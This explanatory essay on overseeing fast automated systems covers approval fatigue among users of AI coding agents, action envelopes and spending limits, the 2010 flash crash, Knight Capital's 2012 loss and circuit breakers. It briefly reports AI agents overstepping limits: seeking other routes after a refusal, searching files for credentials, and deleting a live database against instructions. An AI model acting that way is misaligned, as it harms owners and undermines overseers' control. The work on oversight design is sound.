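Without a filter, a company could have its reviewers check a random 1% of actions, but this catches almost no rare harms. If one action in 100,000 does serious harm, the system takes about four harmful actions a day. Reviewers working around the clock would read 4,320 actions a day and see a harmful one about every 23 days, while about 99 others went through unchecked. They might also fail to recognize the one they saw. Random checks are better suited to common faults. A fault in 2% of actions would turn up about 86 times a day, so the owner would soon notice it and could fix the cause.

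### What happens to people who approve all day

The queueing model also assumes that the reviewer pays as much attention to the hundredth request as to the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year. These rates suggest that attention declines, but they do not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

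An experiment in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

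Anthropic, which makes the filter, published these results to explain why it was turning the filter on by default. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans no longer ask for approval of each action. The testers also worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own database. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably an underestimate for a careful owner. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

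Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those using the filter. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python." Asking for approval of every action can therefore produce less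 oversight than asking about a short list of actions, because people turn the prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often automatic approval is harmless.

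Mitchell and colleagues explain that approval is tiring because the user has to judge each request as an expert would while remembering the agent's plan and previous steps. They also argue that long use of AI wears away the skills needed for oversight, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper relies on existing studies, including one that Passi co-wrote.

Two of those studies concern software developers, and both are small. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where all three researchers worked. The developers rarely watched an agent as it ran. Several assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, or that code was correct if it passed tests. They tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a subject. One had released a feature in a programming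 language they had not known a month earlier. But another read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers complete one task with an agent. All four concentrated at the planning stage, but two looked around the room while the agent worked. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the finished script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

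These studies show people paying little attention to an agent's work, but they don't show people losing skill over months or years. That claim remains an argument, based partly on Bainbridge and on research into other uses of AI. Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, which is plausible but which they have not measured. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans.

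*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust it more. A company should therefore be careful about using a long record of approvals as a reason to give an agent more freedom.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably a matter of taste, not danger, but users must have read them. It seems better to ask people a few questions about what an agent plans to do than many about single commands. Approving a plan is still not enough for irreversible steps, because the agent may depart from it.

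### When approval is worth the wait

Whether to ask a person about an action depends on what the review is likely to save:

expected saving = chance the action is harmful × loss if it is × chance the reviewer stops it

Suppose one payment in 1,000 to new suppliers is fraudulent and would lose $100,000, and a reviewer would stop half of the fraudulent payments. Each review then saves $50 on average and costs $5, if it takes five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. Even a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would save $13.60. If a file edit has one chance in 100,000 of doing $1,000 of damage, a reviewer who stops half of the harmful edits saves half a cent per review on average, while 20 seconds of review costs 33 cents.

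Waiting for approval delays an agent very little when irreversible actions are rare. If an agent makes ten irreversible requests a day and each waits 100 seconds, it loses less than 17 minutes a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and acknowledges that its filter may be worse than manual approval for users who carefully review every action.

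Approval is also useful early in a deployment because people learn how the system behaves. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an agent that was asked to cancel a user's job, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Another agent failed to log in to a service and began searching files for other credentials. Someone who approves each action will see this behavior and can write clearer instructions or set tighter limits.

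*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval. Collecting enough data on common faults takes little time. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen actions contain no fault, we can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3/*n*, so 300 clean reviews suggest a rate below 1%. But showing that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful would take 300,000 clean reviews, or almost 1,700 hours at 20 seconds each, even if reviewers never missed anything. A good early record is therefore a reason to let the agent take reversible actions without approval, but not actions that could, in rare cases, do permanent harm.

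Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because doing so creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on fatigue supports it. This objection does not apply to requiring approval for a short list of actions.

The request also has to give the reviewer enough information to decide. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes showing who asked for the action, why, the exact command and a preview of what it would change. Under this proposal, the approval covers only that command and expires, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action.

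When a person refuses a request, agents look for another route. This can be helpful, as in the four cases at OpenAI where Codex found a safer way to continue, but an agent may also try to get the same harmful result by other means. Claude Code's filter hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep reviewers alert, such as having them write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, giving them regular breaks and moving them between tasks. They also want companies to stop rewarding reviewers for how many actions they approve. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and it is still uncertain how well they help people who supervise agents.

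### Making actions wait

An owner can keep approval possible by slowing the machine down, for example by holding an action until somebody has looked at it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, write such pauses into an application's specification, and other software enforces them, so they don't depend on the agent to stop itself.

An approval system needs a default for when nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends full approval for irreversible or expensive actions, but for medium-risk ones it suggests notifying the user and going ahead unless they cancel within a brief period, such as 30 seconds. With the reviewer from the queueing example, 47% of reviews would finish too late to cancel if the filter sent 0.5% of actions for review, and 86% would if it sent 0.9%. A cancellation period therefore gives little protection when the reviewer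 is busy or away. Irreversible actions should go ahead only if someone approves them.

Holding an action for review has drawbacks even when the reviewer approves it. A task that needs 20 approvals in sequence, with an average delay of 40 seconds each, takes about 13 minutes longer. The situation may also change during the wait. For example, a reviewer might approve the deletion of an old file just after a colleague has started using it again. The system should therefore check that the facts in the request are still true before it acts.

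Batching means that the agent prepares a set of related actions and presents them together before any takes effect. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer notice combined effects, such as 50 small payments to the same account. It saves time only if reading the batch takes less time than reading its parts separately. A large batch may encourage skimming, and one bad item can hold up everything else. If the agent revises its work, the reviewer may have to start again, because the revision can change other parts too. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to start again every time they asked an agent to fix something. Many kept tasks small to make the results easier to review.

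In a staged release, the machine acts on a small part of its target and then waits. An agent that has to email 100,000 customers could send 100 messages, stop for an hour while a person reads the replies, and send the rest if the person approves. The person makes one decision about the whole mailing, with some evidence of its effects. If the replies reveal a mistake, only 100 customers have received the bad message. An hour's wait won't reveal problems that take a week to appear, however, and a single large payment cannot be staged unless the owner splits it up.

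None of these methods helps when waiting itself causes harm, as in missile defense. They are also too slow for most electronic trading. Some stock exchanges deliberately delay orders, but for a different purpose. The US exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds so that its computers can update prices before a faster trader exploits an outdated one. A person who needs one second to notice and react would need a delay almost 3,000 times as long, and a 20-second review would need one about 57,000 times as long. By then, the price the trader based the order on might no longer be available.

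## Setting limits before the machine acts

If a machine cannot wait for approval, a person can still decide beforehand what it may do. An *action envelope* is a class of actions, with set limits, that a named person authorizes in advance so that the machine can take them without asking. Many employees work under similar arrangements. For example, a hotel receptionist may refund up to $200 without calling the manager. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) argues for treating software agents the same way, since institutions already approve rules rather than each action taken under them.

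In that paper's design, an agent acts freely inside the envelope and has to ask a person at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. An action is inside only if it passes four tests, which concern the meaning of the request, the evidence behind the action, the required procedure and the institution's rules. An agent often cannot be certain that it passes, because it has to interpret ordinary language and rely on documents it has looked up. The paper therefore lets the required confidence rise with the severity of the action:

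act without asking if P(action passes all four tests) ≥ threshold for its severity

If an agent must be, say, 90% sure to move a meeting and 99% sure to pay an invoice, one that is 95% sure may move the meeting but not pay the invoice. This works only if the agent's confidence is accurate, because an agent that is confidently wrong will still meet the threshold. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) avoids this problem with a fixed ceiling on the consequence of any single action, however confident the agent is. Anything above the ceiling goes to a person. The ceiling is lower for an agent that carries out its own decisions than for one that only drafts them.

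An envelope also needs a rule for actions that nobody thought of. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into permitted, prohibited and unspecified, and an agent may take a consequential action only if it is on the permitted list. Even a permitted action may have to wait. In the paper's example, an $8,000 order is within all of an agent's standing limits, but the system holds it because it still needs compliance clearance. The envelope can also shrink if evidence of the agent's reliability weakens. For example, the agent may lose the right to execute trades but keep the right to analyze and recommend them.

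*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that only people may change a machine's envelope, the set of limits it must act within. It also calls for a named owner, independent of the team that builds or runs the system, who sets the policy and answers for the results. The machine runs at full speed within the envelope, and people check a sample of its actions afterwards.

### What a limit can bound

The limits in this table are illustrative and apply to an agent that pays a company's bills.

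| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $500 per payment | Loss from one mistake | Many small mistakes |
| Rate | 10 payments an hour | How fast losses grow | Losses that go on for days |
| Total exposure | $5,000 a day in all | Loss in one day | The whole $5,000 going to a fraudster |
| Price | At most 5% above the last price paid | Overpayment per item | Buying far too many items |
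| Place | Only suppliers on an approved list | Who can receive money | A false invoice from a listed supplier |
| Duration | Permission ends on Friday | Harm from a forgotten permission | Anything before Friday |
| Permissions | May pay invoices, may not change bank details | Kinds of harm | Misuse of the permitted action |

Limits are stronger in combination. A size limit alone puts no bound on the total, because the agent can make any number of payments. With the rate limit added, the most it can spend in an eight-hour day is

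$500 per payment × 10 payments an hour × 8 hours = $40,000

The limit on total exposure would stop it at $5,000, after one hour at that pace.

A limit also has to be enforced where the agent cannot bypass it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close as possible to the wallet, the software that controls the agent's money. A payment above the cap then fails even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions. But a wallet can check only simple facts, such as the amount or whether the recipient is on a list. Deciding whether a permitted supplier is appropriate for a particular purchase requires other methods, including referral to a person.

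### The 2010 flash crash

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began with a policy that people had set and a machine carried out. The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The order was large, but Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* notes that the company had made similar trades for decades.

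The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, investigated the market events of May 6, 2010. Their staffs released joint findings on September 30, 2010, which are included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to these findings, the seller used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time." The program capped the total at 75,000 contracts and tied the rate of selling to market volume, but it set no minimum price or duration.

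The same company had once before sold at least as many contracts in a day, according to the trade publication FOW's summary of the findings, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That sale took five hours, and people handled part of it by hand. Selling 75,000 contracts in five hours averages 250 a minute. On May 6 the program took about 20 minutes, averaging 3,750 a minute, or fifteen times as fast.

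It was also a bad day to sell. Investors feared that a European government would default, and share prices were already falling. By early afternoon the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion.

The program started selling at 2:32 p.m. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, who built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce this holding. Their trading raised the market's volume, which made the program sell faster, although the contracts it had already sold may not yet have reached anyone who wanted to keep them.

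A simple model shows how this feedback works. Suppose that other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and that traders resell each contract from the program *k* times within the minute. If *S(t)* is the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, then

S(t+1) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + k) × S(t)]

If *B* is 10,000 and nobody resells, the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, it settles at about 1,960. With more than about ten, it sells more each minute until the order is complete. In the real market, resales varied from second to second, but the model explains why 9% of volume was a poor limit on the program's selling speed, since the program's own sales helped to raise that limit.

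By 2:44 the price of the E-mini had dropped about 3% in three minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, mostly by passing the same contracts back and forth. Their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

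At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold more than half of its order afterwards.

Prices of some individual shares moved even further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Some of these trades matched *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that dealers post only because they must always quote a price. After the market closed, the exchanges canceled the trades that were at least 60% away, but many investors who had sold at less extreme prices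 had to accept their losses. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the crash.

A person at Waddell & Reed could have stopped the program at any point in those 20 minutes, but nobody could have reacted in time to the 14 seconds of frantic trading. If the company had set a price limit that stopped the program once the price was 2% below its starting level, the program would have halted before the frantic trading, while the market was still falling by about 1% a minute.

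### What caused the crash

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that changes in high-frequency traders' holdings had the same relationship to changes in price during the crash of May 6, 2010 as on the three days before it. The team examined every E-mini trade on those four days, by more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and compared changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price, second by second. They disagreed with the many people who blamed fast traders for the crash. An early presentation with the same title cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of that day's price swings.

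The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and together with slower traders who played a similar role, they never held more than 6,000. An order to sell 75,000 was far more than they would hold, so prices had to fall until other buyers stepped in.

But traders who keep to their usual pattern can still make a crash worse. Fast traders usually sell quickly when they hold too much, and prices dropped further when they did so shortly before the pause. The study is also not independent support for the regulators' account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the paper.

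Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that the trouble began when a link between markets broke. Traders called arbitrageurs normally keep the price of the E-mini in line with that of SPY, a fund that follows the same index, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this trading broke down just before the crash, and that the seller sold most of its 75,000 contracts in the minutes after the breakdown. Without arbitrage, the seller could reach only the buyers in the E-mini market. At the worst point, an E-mini cost over 1% less than the equivalent holding in SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally have traded on for an easy profit.

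Menkveld and Yueshen used trading records from Waddell & Reed to estimate that the sale cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million more than it should have, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value. By this estimate, the crash hurt the seller, which may also have been a cause of it. They call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders without intending to trade, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. Prosecutors and the CFTC alleged that his large sell orders, placed some way from the current price, had also contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not establish that his orders caused the crash.

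Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They reconstructed the full list of standing E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders far from the current price built up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied, but on the days they studied, such imbalances had little or no effect on later prices. They also argue that nobody could have foreseen that Sarao's orders would crash the market. They cannot rule out that some trading programs withdrew in response to those distant orders. They find the regulators' explanation, a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market, consistent with the data.

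Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started labeling the reports as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Either event could have encouraged traders to return, or the pause may have allowed the data problem to clear. They describe this idea as preliminary.

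The program's selling alone could hardly have caused the crash, because it sold more contracts after the pause, when prices were rising, than before it. But from 2:32 to 2:45, it accounted for 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 contracts sold, net, by investors reducing their holdings. Investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the program, sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than purchases. This estimate is rough, since some of those buyers came because prices had fallen, but it suggests that a slower sale would have mattered.

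Waddell & Reed could have chosen a better limit without knowing what would make prices fall. A minimum price would have stopped the program whether the fall came from the program's own sales, a broken link between markets or somebody else's fraud.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On August 1, 2012, a software error cost it over $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

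A Knight system called SMARS received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill them. Its servers still held a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the code and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

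In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Knight had almost an hour and a half to act on a warning before the market opened at 9:30 on August 1. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

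When the market opened, the eighth server began filling the same orders repeatedly. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

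Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening, but their monitoring tool made the positions hard to interpret. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions also collected trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

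If the loss grew evenly over the 45 minutes, Knight lost about $170,000 a second, and stopping a minute earlier would have saved about $10 million. The account where the positions piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight also had no firm-wide cap that could block new orders.

We can estimate what such a cap would have saved. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second to a total of $6.65 billion, and Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of them. The table applies the same pace and loss per dollar to several automatic limits. The $100 million and $500 million limits are illustrative.

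| Limit on total positions | Time until the limit stops trading | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | About $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | About $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | About $35 million |
| None, as on August 1 | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |

These estimates assume that trading stops at once. If orders already on their way to the exchanges kept trading for another ten seconds, they would add about $1.7 million to each of the first three losses. Seven cents per dollar is probably too high for a small position, though, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. A $2 million limit might also have often stopped normal trading, because the account served several purposes. But even a limit 250 times as high would have prevented more than 90% of the loss.

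Knight already knew how to build a limit of this kind. In one of its trading groups, certain strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

### The market access rule

The law already required Knight to have such limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply in stages during 2011. The rule applies to brokers with access to the exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves.

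Under the rule, a broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they repeat earlier orders, and they must check for such mistakes over short periods as well as in single orders. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Like an action envelope, the certificate makes a named person answerable for the limits.

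Knight's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but still treated it as a violation. The firm's compliance staff had concluded that Knight met the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that those worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

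Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule covers securities and not futures, so it would not have applied to Waddell & Reed's sale. It also lets each broker set its own thresholds.

### How limits fail

People sometimes cap the wrong quantity. Waddell & Reed limited its program to a share of trading volume, but volume rose as the market became less able to absorb sales. Knight's price limit kept SMARS from trading more than 9.5% away from the best price at the time a customer's order arrived. It did not restrict trading within that range, and it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped either, since the 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each.

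A better limit for Knight would have compared the shares SMARS sent to the exchanges with the shares customers had ordered. The SEC gives such a check as an example of what Knight lacked. The check could have stopped the faulty server as soon as the server tried to fill the same order twice. Limits generally work best when they cap the quantity closest to the harm and avoid measures that the machine's own activity can push up.

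*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* sets a ceiling on single actions but acknowledges that an agent could take many smaller actions that together do more damage than any one action above the ceiling. A cap on the agent's total solves this for one agent. An owner with 50 agents, each capped at $5,000, needs another cap across all of them to keep the combined total below $250,000.

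No owner can limit what other owners do. In the flash crash, each high-frequency trader kept its holdings small, which was sensible for one firm but meant that none would absorb a large sale. When prices fell too far, some firms' trading systems shut down automatically while staff checked the data and the firm's risk. Each shutdown protected the firm itself, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Only someone responsible for the whole market, such as an exchange or a regulator, can set a limit that addresses this problem.

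The third danger is that people loosen a limit when it blocks business. On October 25, 2012, David Miller, a trader at Rochdale Securities, sent Morgan Stanley orders for about $525 million of Apple shares. Rochdale's daily limit was $200 million. The SEC says Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk raised the limit to $500 million and later to $750 million so that the orders could go through. The desk did not know that Miller was using the orders to commit fraud, according to the SEC order quoted by NYU School of Law. The Hill's *SEC fines Morgan Stanley for part in trader scheme* reports that Miller planned to call the order a mistake if the shares fell, and that Morgan Stanley never checked with Rochdale whether the increases were warranted.

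The limit worked as intended that day by blocking the orders and bringing them to a person's attention. The people who could change the limit then raised it, which removed the protection. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for software agents that spend money, requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a biometric check such as a fingerprint. But people also authorized the increases at Morgan Stanley, so a person's consent is not enough by itself. It would be safer to require consent from somebody who gains nothing from the blocked order and who checks it with someone other than the person who placed it.

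An owner can also loosen a limit without editing it. Under *AESP*, an agent may have several spending policies at once, and a payment goes through if any of them allows it. If someone adds an emergency policy with a $10,000 cap to a daily policy with a $100 cap, the agent can spend $10,000 on an ordinary day unless the emergency policy defines an emergency. This design lets an owner grant a new permission without rewriting the old ones, but whoever adds a policy has to consider all the others.

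One sensible arrangement is to let software tighten limits but not loosen them. If an agent starts to behave oddly, a program can reduce the agent's authority at once, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes, and a person can decide later whether to restore it. A mistaken reduction causes some delay, which is usually less harmful than a mistaken increase.

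### Allowing only what people can undo

To address these failures more generally, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an envelope hold only actions that people can reverse within a time the organization can tolerate. If an action falls outside the envelope and cannot wait for approval, the machine must not take it. For example, a security program may immediately block a suspicious source of network traffic if the block expires automatically. Even if someone chose the wrong cap, people can correct the mistake as long as they notice it in time.

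The paper gives an example from 2025, when a programming agent deleted a company's live database despite being instructed not to change anything. The data survived in a snapshot. The agent's maker then separated test data from live data, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Keeping test and live data separate and having a working backup protect a company even when an agent ignores its instructions.

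This rule causes delays because many useful actions are irreversible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a policy of this type to 84 cases, which combine seven classes of action, six amounts of money and two sources of instructions. The agent may act alone in 7 of them, a person reviews 42, and the policy forbids 35. Even when the instruction comes from the agent's own user, every order, payment and deletion goes to a person. The drawback, according to the book, is that actions queue up waiting for review.

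However, some of the 84 cases are more common than others. The agent is allowed to read and draft freely when its user asks, and few of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. A company would need few reviewers to follow the rule if its agents mostly edit documents, but many if they mostly buy things.

Trading fits the rule badly. Exchanges canceled the most extreme trades of May 6, 2010, but let others stand, so a trader cannot count on reversing a mistake. The detailed version of the framework in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also lets a machine act at speed even when nobody can undo the action, if a reliable check, independent of the AI model, can confirm that the action is right. Such a check can show that an order stays within the customer's instructions, but not that the market will absorb it.

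The paper predicts that, when there are many actions, checking a sample of what a machine did within well-chosen limits will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each action. The evidence on approval fatigue makes this plausible, but the paper reports no experiment and the prediction is still untested. It also doesn't cover irreversible harm, because finding an error afterwards helps only if people can repair the damage.

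For fast actions that nobody can undo, an owner can cap the total at an amount they can afford to lose. With a working limit of $100 million, Knight would have lost about $7 million, roughly what it lost on the test data the year before, even though the limit would not have reversed any trades. A company can set such a limit for money because it can compare a possible loss with its capital. Setting one is much harder for machines that can injure people, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves physical systems for separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible.

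## Building halts that trip without a person

A cap on losses works only if something stops the machine when losses reach the cap. If the machine acts within milliseconds, only another machine can stop it in time. US stock markets have had automatic halts of this kind, called circuit breakers, since 1988.

People still design the halt, and they have to choose:

- what to measure, such as a price or the number of orders
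- where to set the threshold
- how long the pause lasts
- what traders may do during the pause
- how trading restarts
- which connected systems have to stop too

The threshold is hard to choose because a tight one causes false alarms and a loose one fails to stop harm. Suppose an exchange checks 10,000 securities every minute of a 390-minute trading day, or 3.9 million checks a day. If normal price changes followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the changes usually vary) would trip about 10,500 times a day with nothing wrong. A threshold of five would trip about twice a day. Real prices make large jumps far more often than a bell curve predicts, so designers have to test a threshold against records of past trading.

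### Stop Logic

The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash came from Stop Logic, a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard against cascades of stop orders. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, or to buy if it rises to one. Suppose the E-mini trades at 1,070 and traders have left stop orders to sell at 1,069, 1,067 and 1,065. If there are few buyers, the first sale may push the price down to 1,067 and set off the second, which may set off the third in the same way. Nobody makes a decision during the cascade, because the traders gave their instructions earlier.

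Kirilenko and colleagues describe how Stop Logic worked for the E-mini in 2010:

1. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, checked whether executing the stop orders would move the price outside a set range. The range was 6 index points in either direction, a little over half a percent.
2. If so, the engine entered a "reserve state." Traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the engine executed none of them.
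3. After five seconds, the engine held the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, and used the collected orders to set a new starting price. For other contracts the pause lasted up to 20 seconds.
4. Normal trading resumed.

Stop Logic calculates how waiting orders would move the price, so it can pause trading before they execute. But it paused only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45 p.m. while the E-mini was already recovering.

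### Limit Up-Limit Down

US regulators and exchanges responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers for single stocks, which they later replaced with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The system prevents trades outside a price band and pauses trading in a stock if its price stays at the edge of the band.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25:

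1. The reference price is the average price of the trades in the previous five minutes. It changes at most every 30 seconds, and only if the new average differs by at least 1%.
2. The bands are 5% below and above the reference price, at $23.75 and $26.25. Exchanges must prevent trades outside them.
3. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $23.75, the stock enters a *limit state* for up to 15 seconds. Buyers can still trade at $23.75, but nobody can trade below it.
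4. If buyers take the offers at $23.75 or sellers cancel them within the 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on all exchanges and then resumes with an auction.

A rising stock goes through the same steps when the highest bid reaches $26.25. Most stocks of smaller companies have 10% bands, and stocks between $0.75 and $3 have 20% bands. For large companies' stocks, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

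Because the bands follow the average, they stop sudden falls but not slow ones. If a price falls steadily and trades are spread evenly, the five-minute average is roughly the price from two and a half minutes ago. The price reaches the lower band only if it falls 5% in that time:

5% / 2.5 minutes = 2% a minute

If a stock falls 1% a minute, its price bands move down with it and trading never pauses, however far the price falls. This is partly deliberate, since bad news can justify a large fall. A drop of 0.8% in a second counts as a mini flash crash, but it doesn't trigger a pause either, because it stays well inside a 5% band. The system is designed for cases like Accenture's fall from $39.98 to one cent, where a 5% band around $39.98 would have blocked every trade below $37.98.

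In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 389 limit states and 43 pauses on an average day. About 11% of limit states led to a pause, much as in 2024, and the rest ended within 15 seconds. Pauses were rare in the top tier, where the stocks of roughly 1,000 large companies together paused about twice every five days. Smaller companies' stocks priced at $3 or more made up 41% of the securities but had about 65% of the pauses.

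### Five seconds and five minutes

In a five-second pause, an alert trader has time to press a button that cancels all their orders, but not to find out why the market fell. A program that reacts within a millisecond has time to react 5,000 times. It can cancel outdated offers, recalculate its risk and send new orders.

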